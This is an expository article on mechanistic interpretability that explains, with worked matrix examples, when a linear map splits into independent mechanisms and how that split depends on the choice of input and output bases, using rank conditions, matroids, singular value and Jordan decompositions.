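# Basis dependence of mechanistic decompositions: when a linear map splits into independent mechanisms and when the split survives a change of basis

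## What does it mean for a linear map to split into independent mechanisms?

A linear map is a rule that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying the entries by fixed numbers and adding the results. For example, the rule that takes a and b to 2a, a + b and 5b is linear, but a rule containing a² or ab is not. Neural networks consist largely of linear maps with simple nonlinear steps in between, and training adjusts the fixed numbers, which are the network's weights. Some linear maps split into independent mechanisms, so that one set of inputs alone determines one set of outputs and the remaining inputs alone determine the remaining outputs. A researcher can then study, alter or delete one mechanism without affecting the rest. But this split can depend on the basis, which is the choice of coordinates used to describe the inputs. Writing the same inputs in different coordinates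 can hide a split, or reveal one in a map that seemed to have none.

The subject matters mostly in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then test it. The later steps depend on how the network is divided, and the paper asks how to carve it "at its joints". The most obvious parts to choose have not worked well. Single neurons, the hidden units of a layer, often respond to several unrelated things, as do attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. Whole layers seem too coarse.

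We can split a network's activations, the numbers it computes on a particular input, or its weights, which stay the same for every input. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) says that activations represent information, and that weight matrices take in that information, transform it and produce new information for later layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives partly practical reasons for dividing the weights. Someone who knew which weights did what could edit a network's behaviour predictably, and would have a better chance of foreseeing how it behaves on unfamiliar data. The paper also acknowledges that a network's parameters form one long vector with no obvious division into parts. For a single weight matrix, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes the goal as a set of mechanisms that each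 have one functional role. Whether a matrix has such parts is a question of linear algebra.

### Vectors, bases and matrices

A vector can be written as a list of numbers such as (5, 1), but the list identifies a vector only once we choose a basis, a set of directions that combine in exactly one way to give any vector in the space. On a map with the basis directions "one step east" and "one step north", (5, 1) is the point five steps east and one step north of the origin. We could instead use the directions "one step east and one north" and "one step east and one south", which are (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the old coordinates. The same point then has coordinates (3, 2), because 3·(1, 1) + 2·(1, −1) = (5, 1).

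A matrix records a linear map once there is a basis for the space the map reads from (the input basis) and a basis for the space it writes to (the output basis). These are separate choices, and the two spaces need not even have the same number of dimensions. The matrix has one column for each input coordinate and one row for each output coordinate. The entry in row i and column j is the weight with which input j enters output i, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

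output i = W(i,1)·input 1 + W(i,2)·input 2 + …

A zero in row i and column j means that output i does not depend on input j at all.

The support of a vector, or of a row or column of a matrix, is the set of positions where it is not zero. The support of column j lists the outputs that depend on input j, and the support of row i lists the inputs on which output i depends. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of columns one can pick such that none of them is a linear combination of the others; counting rows gives the same number. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has no zero entries, so every row and column has full support, but its rank is one because its second row is twice its first. The rank of a map is the same in every basis, but supports depend on the choice of coordinates, and a split is defined in terms of supports.

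### Splits, and the graph that finds them

A split is a way to sort the inputs and outputs of a matrix into equally many groups, and to pair each input group with its own output group, so that every nonzero entry joins an input to an output in the paired group. A mechanism is the part of the matrix in the columns of one input group and the rows of its paired output group, with zeros everywhere else, and it must contain at least one nonzero entry. The mechanisms add up to the whole matrix, and no two share an input or an output.

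Mechanisms are independent if changing the inputs of one, or setting all its weights to zero, leaves the outputs of the others unchanged. This is not statistical independence, so the inputs can be correlated in the data.

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to images in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*. They treat an image as the output of a function whose inputs describe the objects in the scene. Each object has its own group of inputs, called a "slot", which holds properties such as position, shape and colour. Their condition is that no pixel depends on more than one slot. The matrix that describes how small changes in the inputs alter the pixels then has its nonzero entries in separate blocks, once the pixels are suitably ordered. This order may change from scene to scene because objects move. For a linear map, one order works for every input,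 because the map responds to a change of input in the same way everywhere. However, Brady and colleagues start with the inputs already grouped, and a weight matrix doesn't come with such groups.

The suitable order matters because a split is easy to overlook. Take a matrix A with three inputs and four outputs, shown on the left below:

```
        in1  in2  in3                in1  in3  in2
out1     0    2    0         out2     5    1    0
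out2     5    0    1         out4     3    0    0
out3     0    4    0         out1     0    0    2
out4     3    0    0         out3     0    0    4
```

The matrix on the right has the same entries, with the rows and columns reordered so that two rectangular blocks lie along the diagonal and every entry outside them is zero. Such a matrix is called block-diagonal. A map splits in given coordinates exactly when some reordering of its matrix's rows and columns gives this form with two or more blocks that are not entirely zero. The blocks need not be square, and they may contain zeros, as the upper one does.

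Trying every order of the rows and columns is impractical for a matrix with thousands of rows, but a graph makes it unnecessary. Hu, Im and colleagues (2021) use one in *A Semismooth Newton-Type Method for the Nearest Doubly Stochastic Matrix Problem*, a paper on numerical optimisation. The graph has one dot for every input and one for every output, with a line between input j and output i whenever the entry in row i and column j is not zero. Any dot, together with all the dots that can be reached from it along the lines, forms a connected component. Repeating the search from a dot not yet in a component, until none remain, finds all the components. In the graph of A, input 1 is connected to outputs 2 and 4, and output 2 is connected to input 3, so these four dots form one component. The other contains input 2 and outputs 1 and 3. Hu and colleagues call a matrix connected when no reordering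 of its rows and columns gives two diagonal blocks, which is equivalent to its graph having a single component.

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) uses a simpler version of the graph, with dots only for the inputs and a line between two inputs whenever the supports of their columns overlap. Those supports overlap exactly when some output depends on both inputs, so this version groups the inputs in the same way, as long as no column is entirely zero.

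The components give the finest split of the matrix. In any split, no line of the graph can join two different mechanisms, because that line would represent a nonzero entry where the split requires a zero. Each component therefore lies entirely inside one mechanism, and every possible split is a way of grouping components. Three components, for example, allow five splits: all separate, three ways of merging two of them, and the trivial split with everything in one group. Two analysts who use the same coordinates and divide the matrix as far as possible must find the same mechanisms. They can differ only in where they assign idle coordinates, such as an input whose column is all zeros, because these belong to no mechanism.

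The procedure is limited because it counts every nonzero entry as a link, however small. If the zero that links input 2 to output 4 in A were changed to 0.001, the two components would merge, although the map would hardly change. Ordinary training seldom leaves weights at exactly zero, so the graph of a raw weight matrix will typically be one large component. A single component is therefore weak evidence that a map has no parts, even before considering a change of basis.

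### The same map in other coordinates

A smaller matrix M, with rows (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3), can show the effect of a change of coordinates. It maps the inputs x₁ and x₂ to the four outputs x₁, 2x₁, x₂ and 3x₂. Its graph connects input 1 to outputs 1 and 2, and input 2 to outputs 3 and 4. The graph has two components, so M has two mechanisms, each of rank one. M maps the point (5, 1) to (5, 10, 1, 3).

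Now describe the inputs differently. Any change of basis amounts to multiplying the old coordinates by an invertible matrix, one whose effect another matrix can undo. Write x′ = Px for the new input coordinates and y′ = Qy for the new output coordinates. The old matrix W gives y = Wx. Since x = P⁻¹x′, where P⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes P, it follows that y′ = QWP⁻¹x′, and the matrix of the map in the new coordinates is

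W′ = Q W P⁻¹.

Textbooks differ in whether P and Q convert old coordinates to new ones or new ones to old. *Change of Basis*, a university handout, uses the second convention, so it writes A′ = Q⁻¹AP. Both conventions describe the same change of basis.

For M, we keep the output basis, so Q is the identity, and use the two diagonal directions from the map example as the new input basis. The new coordinates are x′₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and x′₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2, so x₁ = x′₁ + x′₂ and x₂ = x′₁ − x′₂. Substituting these into the four outputs gives the matrix M′ in the two right-hand columns.

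| | M: x₁ | M: x₂ | M′: x′₁ | M′: x′₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Output 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

All eight entries of M′ are nonzero, whereas M had only four nonzero entries, so each input now has a line to each output and the graph is a single component. The map is still the same. The point that had coordinates (5, 1) now has coordinates (3, 2), and M′ sends it to (3 + 2, 6 + 4, 3 − 2, 9 − 6), which is (5, 10, 1, 3) as before. Goel (2025), in *Change of Basis*, a set of lecture notes on the mathematics of machine learning, presents this as a convenience, since the same transformation can look very different and be much easier to work with in a well-chosen basis, but it is more of a worry for someone who wants to count mechanisms.

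After the change of basis, the mechanism that feeds outputs 1 and 2 has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the one that feeds outputs 3 and 4 has the rows (1, −1) and (3, −3). They still share no output, but each now depends on both inputs, which the definition forbids. The split fails because the change mixes inputs from different mechanisms. Swapping the two inputs, or measuring one of them in different units, would leave the two components intact. In a matrix like A, one could also mix inputs 1 and 3 with each other, since they belong to the same mechanism.

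### Visible, existing and meaningful splits

M has two mechanisms and M′ has one, even though they represent the same map. These counts don't contradict each other, because "the map splits" can mean three different things.

One claim is that a split is visible, meaning that the graph in the current coordinates has more than one component with a line in it. A computer can check this quickly from the table of numbers. The claim is true of M but false of M′.

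A weaker claim is that a split exists, meaning that it is visible either in the present coordinates or after some allowed change of them. A split can therefore exist without being visible. M′ has such a split if we may rewrite the inputs freely, since undoing the change brings back M, but not if we may only reorder them. We therefore need to specify the allowed changes when we say that a split exists. Allowing more changes makes it easier for a split to exist, so its existence is less informative. Brady and colleagues describe an object with such a split. Its description numbers all affect both of two groups of pixels, yet it still splits into two independent pieces. Their criterion compares ranks instead of looking for zeros. This can work because rewriting the inputs cannot break the relations between rows. In M′, the second row is still twice the first, and the fourth is still three times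 the third.

Calling a split meaningful makes a further claim, that its mechanisms are parts that do separate work in the network. The matrix alone is not enough to establish this. Written by columns, M′ sends an input to x′₁·(1, 2, 1, 3) + x′₂·(1, 2, −1, −3). Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the network's data. Then x′₂ is always zero, so the division into columns of M′ uses only one rank-one piece, whereas the split of M uses both its mechanisms for every input except zero. Suppose instead that exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is nonzero on each input. Then the split of M uses one mechanism per input, while the division into columns of M′ always uses both pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues look for divisions in which as few parts as possible matter on any one input. By that measure, the better way to divide this map depends on the data, even though the weights are the same in both cases.

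They start without a firm view of what a mechanism is, and assume only that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. If their components have all the properties they ask for, they regard them as strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, but a footnote adds that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models. Linear algebra can't settle whether they exist, or which changes of coordinates should be allowed. The choice of allowed changes depends partly on whether the network acts differently on some directions than on others.

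Once the allowed changes of basis are fixed, algebra can determine whether a split into independent mechanisms exists. An analyst studying a trained network is usually in the position of someone who has M′ but has never seen M. M′ has eight nonzero entries and a connected graph, and the analyst has to find out whether an allowed change of basis would split it into two mechanisms.

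## Which splits survive a change of the input basis?

The analyst who has only M′ can settle the matter by comparing ranks, provided that the output coordinates stay fixed. Fixing them makes sense when each output means something by itself, as a pixel does. The input basis is then free, and the analyst may replace a matrix W by WB for any invertible matrix B. (In the earlier notation, B is P⁻¹ and Q is the identity.)

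A change of input basis multiplies every row of W by the same invertible matrix B, so it preserves the linear relations among the rows, as the change from M to M′ did. It adds no new relations, because multiplying by the inverse of B shows that any relation among the new rows also holds among the rows of W. Every group of rows therefore has the same rank in every input basis, and a test that uses only these ranks gives the same result in all of them.

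### The rank condition

Brady and colleagues devised such a test in order to define a single object in an image. Their condition that no pixel depends on more than one slot, which they call compositionality, stops two slots from drawing the same object, but one slot could still draw two objects. To exclude that, they use the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, which for a linear map is simply its matrix. The mechanism of a slot, in their definition, consists of the Jacobian's rows for the pixels that the slot affects. Two groups of these rows, S₁ and S₂, are independent when

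rank(S₁ and S₂ together) = rank(S₁) + rank(S₂),

and a mechanism is irreducible when no division of its pixels into two groups satisfies this equation.

The rank of a group of rows is the number of input dimensions that the group uses. Suppose one group of pixels uses three dimensions and another uses two. If they use five together, they share none, but if they use only four, they share one. The joint rank can never exceed the sum of the two groups' ranks. Brady and colleagues took the idea from research on causality, where a common principle holds that physical processes consist of modules that share no information. An earlier formal version of the principle used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. No algorithm can compute that length in general, whereas ranks are easy to compute.

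Matthes and colleagues start from the columns instead. They call two groups of inputs "Type D" independent (D for disjointness) when no output responds to both. So if an input vector u is nonzero only in one group and v is nonzero only in the other, the entrywise product of Wu and Wv must be zero. For a linear map, this is the separation a split requires. A group is reducible if its input space divides into two smaller spaces that are independent of each other in this way. These spaces need not line up with the input axes, so the definition already allows for a change of basis. Reducibility is hard to check directly because even a plane divides into two lines in infinitely many ways.

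Their Proposition 5 replaces this infinite search with a finite one. Suppose W has full column rank, meaning that its rank equals its number of inputs. We sort the rows of W into groups, each of rank at least one, under the rank condition, which requires the ranks of the groups to add up to the rank of W. The largest number of groups we can form this way equals the largest number of mechanisms visible in any input basis.

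The condition "each of rank at least one" must apply both to the K groups that exist and to the K + 1 groups that the proposition rules out. The printed proposition applies it to the K groups but describes the K + 1 groups only as non-empty. Read literally, it fails for any matrix with a row of zeros, because that row has rank zero and can be made a group of its own without changing the sum.

### Why the condition works

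The proof has to show that a visible split makes the ranks add up, and that whenever the ranks add up, the split is visible in some basis.

Suppose the map splits into K mechanisms in some input basis. Each mechanism's rows then have nonzero entries only in that mechanism's columns. If a linear combination of all the rows is zero, the part from each mechanism's rows must also be zero, because no other rows contribute in that mechanism's columns and its own rows are zero everywhere else. Every linear relation among the rows is therefore a sum of relations within single mechanisms.

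We pick a largest possible set of independent rows from each mechanism. No relation connects chosen rows from different mechanisms, so all the chosen rows together are independent, and every other row is a combination of them. The number of chosen rows is therefore both the rank of the whole matrix and the sum of the mechanisms' ranks. Since ranks do not depend on the input basis, the same groups of rows satisfy the rank condition in W.

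Conversely, suppose the rows of W fall into K groups whose ranks add up to r, the rank of W. We again pick enough independent rows from each group that every row in the group is a combination of them. Every row of W is then a combination of the r rows picked in total. Fewer than r rows could not achieve this, so the picked rows are independent across groups as well as within them.

The picked outputs can serve as the new input coordinates. For example, if row 1 is a pick, one new coordinate is the value of output 1. Because W has full column rank, there are as many picks as inputs, so they make a complete set of coordinates. Every remaining output is a combination of only the picks in its own group, so reordering the rows and columns by group gives a matrix with K separate blocks.

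Each visible split thus gives a grouping that satisfies the rank condition, and each such grouping gives a visible split with at least as many mechanisms as the grouping has groups. So the maximum number of mechanisms in a visible split equals the maximum number of groups in a grouping that satisfies the rank condition.

We assume full column rank only for convenience. Without it, there are fewer picks than inputs, and we can complete the basis with any further coordinates that make the change of basis invertible. No output depends on these extra coordinates, so their columns are zero and they belong to no mechanism.

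### A dense matrix that splits and a sparser one that does not

The rows of M′ are (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, −1) and (3, −3), and its rank is two. Rows 1 and 2 together have rank one, and so do rows 3 and 4. These ranks add up to the rank of M′, so a split exists even though M′ has no zeros. The proof also gives a basis that shows the split. Taking outputs 1 and 3 as the new coordinates gives x′₁ + x′₂ and x′₁ − x′₂, which are the original x₁ and x₂, so the matrix becomes M again. Grouping row 1 with row 3 and row 2 with row 4 fails the test because each pair has rank two, and the ranks add up to four.

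The matrix N with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) has outputs x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Its rank is also two. Dividing the rows into two groups leaves one row alone, with rank one, and puts the other two together. No two rows are multiples of each other, so the pair has rank two and the ranks sum to three. Three separate groups also give a sum of three. Both sums exceed the rank of N, so no input basis can split it. Any basis that gives outputs 1 and 2 separate coordinates makes output 3 depend on both. N might still have useful parts if mechanisms could share an output, but Type D independence does not allow this.

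N has two zeros among its six entries, while M′ has none among its eight. Judging by the number of zeros would give the wrong answer for both matrices.

### Why there is only one finest split

Matthes and colleagues use a pigeonhole argument to show that different groupings that satisfy the rank condition contain the same number of mechanisms, provided no group can be divided further. Suppose one basis shows K irreducible mechanisms and another shows more than K. The K mechanisms cannot each lie inside a single group of the second basis, so at least one has rows in two or more groups. The second basis keeps those pieces in separate columns, so their ranks add up to the mechanism's rank. The mechanism is then reducible, which contradicts the assumption. An analyst can therefore divide groups in any order and will reach the maximum number of mechanisms once no group can be divided further.

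The groups themselves must also agree, apart from rows of zeros. This follows from matroid theory. In *What Is a Matroid?*, Oxley (2014) credits the idea to a 1935 paper by Whitney and defines a matroid as a finite set with a list of its "independent" subsets. The list must not be empty, and it must contain every subset of each set on it. If one independent set has one more element than another, some element found only in the larger set can be added to the smaller one without making it dependent. Oxley proves that the columns of any matrix form a matroid, where "independent" means linearly independent. The rows do too, since they are the columns of the transposed matrix. The matroid of W's rows records only which sets of rows are independent, so it is the same in every input basis.

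A circuit is a dependent set that becomes independent when we remove any one of its elements. In M′, rows 1 and 2 form one circuit, and rows 3 and 4 form another. N has only one circuit, which contains all three rows.

The rank condition holds exactly when every circuit stays inside a single group. Suppose the ranks of two groups add up but a circuit crosses between them. Some combination of the circuit's rows, with every coefficient nonzero, equals zero, so the part from one group is minus the part from the other and lies in both spans. Because the ranks add up, the spans share only the zero vector, so both parts are zero. The circuit's rows in one group are then dependent, which is impossible because a circuit has no smaller dependent subset. Conversely, if no circuit crosses, independent rows chosen from each group remain independent when combined, so the ranks add up. Any dependence among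 the chosen rows would contain a circuit inside one group, but the rows chosen from that group are independent.

Two elements of a matroid belong to the same connected component if some circuit contains both. *Discrete Mathematics 8. Connectivity* (2024), a chapter of university course notes, proves that this relation is transitive, so if one circuit contains rows 1 and 2 and another contains rows 2 and 3, some circuit contains rows 1 and 3. The rows therefore divide into components in exactly one way, and every grouping that satisfies the rank condition either keeps the components separate or merges some of them.

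A row of zeros is a circuit by itself, since a zero vector is linearly dependent. It forms its own component but has rank zero, so it is not a mechanism and we may assign it to any group. A row that is not a linear combination of the others lies in no circuit, so it forms a mechanism with a single output.

The grouping of outputs also determines where the mechanisms read from. A basis direction that belongs to one mechanism must have no effect on the outputs of any other. In M′, outputs 3 and 4 stay at zero along the direction (1, 1), and outputs 1 and 2 stay at zero along (1, −1). These are the only choices, apart from scale. A mechanism of higher rank has a whole space of such directions, and the analyst can choose any basis within it. (If W lacks full column rank, one can also add directions that affect no output at all.)

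### Finding the mechanisms

Ordinary column reduction, followed by the graph search that finds visible splits, identifies the components. Testing the rank condition on every division of the rows into two groups is impractical for a real weight matrix, since even forty rows allow more than 500 billion divisions.

To reduce the columns, the analyst chooses a nonzero entry and divides its column by it, so that the entry becomes 1. The analyst then subtracts multiples of that column from the others until the rest of the entry's row is zero, and repeats the process with a nonzero entry in an unused column until every unused column is zero. Each step is an invertible change of the input basis. For M′, subtracting column 1 from column 2 gives (0, 0, −2, −6). Dividing by −2 gives (0, 0, 1, 3), and subtracting this from column 1 gives (1, 2, 0, 0). These are the columns of M, so the analyst has recovered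 M from M′ alone.

A slightly larger example has a mechanism that uses two input dimensions. The matrix on the left has no zeros, and the one on the right is its reduced form:

```
        in1  in2  in3                new1  new2  new3
out1     1    1    1         out1     1     0     0
out2     1   −1    1         out2     0     1     0
out3     1    2   −2         out3     0     0     1
out4     2   −2    2         out4     0     2     0
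out5     2    3   −1         out5     1     0     1
```

In the reduced form, outputs 1, 2 and 3 are the new coordinates. Output 4 is twice output 2, and output 5 is the sum of outputs 1 and 3. One component of the graph contains outputs 1, 3 and 5, and the other contains outputs 2 and 4. Their ranks are two and one, which add up to the total rank of three. The component of rank two has the same pattern as N, so it cannot split further.

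One particular basis is enough to reveal the split, even though most bases hide it, because every line in the reduced graph reflects a circuit. Each row outside the picks is a combination of picked rows, and its nonzero entries mark the ones it uses. That row and the picks it uses form a circuit, because there is only one way to write a row in terms of independent picks. All the rows in one component of the graph therefore belong to the same component of the matroid. The graph's components also cannot be finer than the matroid's, since they are a visible split and satisfy the rank condition, so the two groupings are the same.

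*Matroids and Canonical Forms* (2017) describes this correspondence between the nonzero entries of a reduced matrix and its circuits. In *Stability, fragility, and Rota's Conjecture*, Mayhew, Whittle and van Zwam (2010) state the connectivity result for a matrix made of an identity matrix next to another matrix A. The matroid of the full matrix is connected exactly when the graph of A's nonzero entries is connected. The matroid's elements are columns, so we have to transpose the matrix to apply the result to outputs. *Cotangent cohomology and higher-order obstructions of matroids* (2026) uses the same equivalence as a standard fact.

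The equivalence holds for any choice of picks. In the example, we could have used outputs 1, 4 and 5 as coordinates. Output 2 would then be half of output 4, and output 3 would be output 5 minus output 1, which gives the same two groups. The mathematical software Macaulay2 can also do the grouping with the command *components M*, which returns the connected components of a matroid M.

### Which basis changes keep the split visible

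If an input basis shows the finest split of a matrix with full column rank, the split stays visible in any new input basis whose directions each combine inputs from only one mechanism. This is because each new direction then affects only that mechanism's outputs.

Suppose instead that a new direction b is the sum of a nonzero part b₁ from one mechanism's inputs and a nonzero part b₂ from another's. Full column rank ensures that Wb₁ and Wb₂ are both nonzero, and they cannot cancel because they affect different outputs. The column for b therefore connects an output of one mechanism to an output of the other. This merges the two mechanisms completely, even if the column has nonzero entries for only a few of their outputs, because any visible group consists of whole irreducible mechanisms. Matthes and colleagues describe the result as a gap, in which a basis aligned with the K irreducible mechanisms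 shows K components and every other basis shows fewer.

Very few input bases are aligned with the mechanisms. If we replace the input direction (1, 0) of M by (1, 0.001), its column becomes (1, 2, 0.001, 0.003) and the matrix no longer shows the split. For a map with 1,000 inputs in ten groups of 100, a change of basis that mixes only within groups has 100,000 free entries, compared with a million for an arbitrary change. A basis drawn at random from a continuous distribution hides the split with probability one. When nothing has aligned the inputs with the mechanisms, we should therefore expect a dense matrix even if the split exists.

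All this assumes that the analyst may use any invertible change, including ones that stretch the space or alter angles. An analyst who allows only rotations will find fewer splits. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0) form one group of rank 1, and (1, 1) and (3, 3) form another. All four rows together have rank 2, so they satisfy the rank condition, but no rotation of the inputs makes their split visible. When a split is visible, rows from different mechanisms have no nonzero column in common, so they are perpendicular. The rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) are at 45 degrees, and rotation preserves that angle.

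### When the answer is known in advance

Under the rank condition, every output is a mechanism by itself whenever the rank equals the number of outputs, because all the rows are then independent and there are no circuits. The basis that shows this split uses the outputs as input coordinates. Every map of this kind has such a basis, so the split reveals nothing about how the map is organised.

This case is common because a matrix of random numbers with no more outputs than inputs has independent rows with probability one. A weight matrix that maps a wide layer to a narrower one will therefore usually split completely, both before and after training, so the split is not evidence of anything the network learned.

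No input basis splits a generic matrix that has more outputs than its rank r. A matrix is generic here if every set of r rows is independent, a pattern Oxley calls a uniform matroid. A matrix of random numbers with more outputs than inputs is generic with probability one. A split would require dividing the rows into two nonempty groups whose ranks add up to r, but the sum is always larger. If both groups have fewer than r rows, their ranks equal their sizes, which add up to the number of outputs and so exceed r. If one group has at least r rows, its rank is r, and the other group's rank is at least one.

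The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) split completely, but adding just one more output, (1, 1), makes them a single mechanism. Adding (2, 0) instead would leave two. An irreducible mechanism with several outputs must have more outputs than its rank, since otherwise its rows would be independent and each output would split off. The number of mechanisms with more than one output is therefore at most the total number of outputs minus the rank. For M this limit is 4 − 2 = 2, and M reaches it. Brady and colleagues and Matthes and colleagues work with images, which typically have far more pixels than the scene has underlying variables, so the limit is high in their setting and a split can be informative.

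In a matrix with many more outputs than inputs, an exact split into mechanisms with several outputs would be strong evidence of structure, because random numbers almost never produce one. But a little noise destroys the split. If the last entry of M′ changes from −3 to −3.001, rows 3 and 4 are no longer multiples of each other, and their joint rank rises to two. The ranks then add up to three while the whole matrix still has rank two, so the exact test finds only one mechanism. In the coordinates x₁ and x₂, the last row has changed only from (0, 3) to (−0.0005, 3.0005). To detect the two mechanisms in the altered matrix, an analyst would need approximate ranks and a rule for how small a number must be to count as zero.

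## What is left of a split when both bases may change?

The rank condition works in any input basis, but it requires fixed output coordinates. For example, if the four outputs of M are y₁ to y₄, rotating the plane of y₂ and y₃ by 45 degrees replaces those two outputs with (y₂ − y₃)/√2 and (y₂ + y₃)/√2. The rows of the matrix become (1, 0), (2, −1)/√2, (2, 1)/√2 and (0, 3). No two of these rows are parallel, so the rotated matrix fails the rank condition, as N did, and no input basis can split it. Undoing the rotation restores M and both its mechanisms.

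This is not a serious problem for images, because nobody has a reason to rotate one pixel into another, and the Type D independence of Matthes and colleagues assumes fixed output coordinates. But the output of a weight matrix inside a network may serve only as input to another matrix, and then it is less clear why its coordinates should be fixed.

### Every map splits completely when both bases are free

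Suppose the analyst may apply any invertible P to the inputs and any invertible Q to the outputs, so that W becomes QWP⁻¹. Column reduction already makes some outputs equal to input coordinates, and every other output is a linear combination of these. The analyst can now subtract that combination from each of the other outputs, which makes them zero. In M, replacing y₂ with y₂ − 2y₁ and y₄ with y₄ − 3y₃ leaves the rows (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0).

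The same steps split N, which no input basis could split. Its outputs are x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Subtracting the first two from the third leaves the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so N now has two mechanisms.

If both bases can be chosen freely, every matrix of rank r can be reduced to r ones on a diagonal with zeros everywhere else. The survey *Cluster algebras, quiver representations and triangulated categories* (2008) describes the result as a sum of small pieces. A map with n inputs and p outputs has r pieces with one input and one output each, n − r inputs that have no effect, and p − r outputs that are always zero. Two matrices of the same size therefore represent the same map in different bases exactly when they have the same rank. A trained 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of full rank becomes the identity matrix, and so does a random matrix of the same size and rank.

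The rank determines how many mechanisms there are, but not which ones. For M, we can take any two independent input directions v₁ and v₂ and use Mv₁ and Mv₂ as the first two output directions. The matrix then has two ones on its diagonal. Choosing (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives the division of M′ into columns, which is now as good a split as the original. The inputs that the map sends to zero and the outputs it can reach are the same in every basis, but they do not distinguish one mechanism from another.

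### What rotations preserve

To learn more than the rank, an analyst has to restrict the allowed changes of basis. One option is to allow only rotations and reflections of the two spaces, which preserve lengths and angles. Every matrix can still be made diagonal, through the singular value decomposition, and the diagonal entries now give more information than the rank.

We can construct the singular value decomposition by first finding the input vector of length one that gives the longest output. The length of that output is the largest singular value. Any input perpendicular to this vector must give an output perpendicular to the longest one, because otherwise we could lengthen the output by tilting the vector slightly towards or away from that input. We can therefore repeat the search among the perpendicular inputs until only inputs with zero output remain. This gives a set of perpendicular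 input directions, each paired with its own output direction, and the output directions are also perpendicular to each other.

M maps an input (a, b) of length one to an output with squared length 5a² + 10b². This is largest at (0, 1), so the singular values are √10 and √5, and the input directions are the original x₂ and x₁. The output directions are those of the two columns, (0, 0, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 0, 0), so the singular value decomposition gives exactly the two mechanisms of M.

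It also finds them after the output rotation that made the rank condition fail. The columns of the rotated matrix are (1, √2, √2, 0) and (0, −1/√2, 1/√2, 3), which share two outputs but are still perpendicular, with lengths √5 and √10. Rotating the outputs keeps perpendicular columns perpendicular, even when their supports stop being disjoint. Matthes and colleagues mention an earlier proposal, Independent Mechanism Analysis, that defines independent mechanisms by perpendicular columns of the Jacobian. For a linear map, that condition is informative only if the input basis is restricted, because every matrix has perpendicular columns in the input basis given by its singular value decomposition.

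The singular values are the same for every choice of rotations. If the nonzero singular values all differ, each input direction and its output partner are also fixed, except that we can reverse both together. If two singular values are equal, we can rotate their directions into each other freely. For the identity matrix, whose singular values are all one, any set of perpendicular directions can serve as the singular directions, so the decomposition singles out none of them.

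M would have this problem if its last entry were 2 instead of 3. Both columns would have length √5, and the decomposition would not distinguish x₁ and x₂ from any other perpendicular pair, although the rank condition would still separate the outputs into the same two groups. Nearly equal singular values also cause trouble in practice. The matrix with rows (1, 0.001) and (0.001, 1) is almost the identity, with singular values 1.001 and 0.999. An error of one part in a thousand completely determines its singular directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1).

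A change of input basis that alters angles disrupts the singular components more. For example, the shear x₁ = x′₁ + x′₂, x₂ = x′₂ changes the rows of M to (1, 1), (2, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 3). The singular values are then approximately 4.13 and 1.71, with input directions (0.38, 0.92) and (0.92, −0.38). Each direction affects all four outputs, so each singular component mixes both mechanisms. The rank condition still works because rows 1 and 2 are parallel, as are rows 3 and 4.

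So each test works under a change that makes the other fail. If we apply both the shear and the output rotation, neither test recovers the mechanisms. The singular value decomposition also splits maps that the rank condition does not. It splits N into two rank-one components, with input directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) and singular values √3 and 1. It does the same to a matrix of random numbers, so singular components are not evidence of separate mechanisms. This matters when researchers treat the singular vectors of trained weights as units.

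### One basis for both sides

When the input and output spaces are the same, as when a map's output becomes its next input, the analyst chooses one basis instead of two, and W becomes PWP⁻¹. Matrices related in this way are called similar. Choosing only one basis gives much less freedom to change the matrix. For example, the identity matrix stays unchanged in every basis because PIP⁻¹ = I, and so does twice the identity, whereas two freely chosen bases would allow both maps to be represented by the same matrix.

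A split must now pair each group of inputs with the same group of outputs. This means it divides the space into invariant subspaces, which the map sends into themselves. The simplest is a line on which the map only multiplies by a number. The nonzero vectors on the line are eigenvectors, and the number is their eigenvalue.

The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), for example, has a connected graph. It leaves (1, 0) unchanged and doubles (1, 1). In the basis formed by these two vectors, the matrix is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, so the map splits into two mechanisms. No rotation could produce this split, because the two directions are 45 degrees apart. The eigenvalues 1 and 2 are the same in every basis, and because they differ, the lines along these two directions are the only ones that the map sends into themselves. The eigenvectors with a given eigenvalue, together with zero, form its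 eigenspace. Where an eigenspace has more than one dimension, the analyst can again choose any basis within it.

Some maps do not split at all. The standard example is the Jordan block with rows (λ, 1) and (0, λ), which sends (a, b) to (λa + b, λb). If an eigenvector (a, b) had b nonzero, the second entry would make its eigenvalue λ. The first entry would then give λa + b = λa, so b would be zero, a contradiction. A split of the plane needs two invariant lines, and this map has only the line through (1, 0).

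The Jordan block contains a smaller invariant part, but there is no second invariant part to complete the split. The second coordinate affects the first, but the first never affects the second. *Representations of quivers via reflection functors* (Krause, 2008) proves the general case. A Jordan block of size p has λ in every diagonal entry and ones just above the diagonal. Its invariant subspaces form a single chain in which each contains the one before, so the space can't be split into two smaller invariant subspaces. Over the complex numbers, every square matrix splits into Jordan blocks, and their sizes and eigenvalues are the same however we carry out the split.

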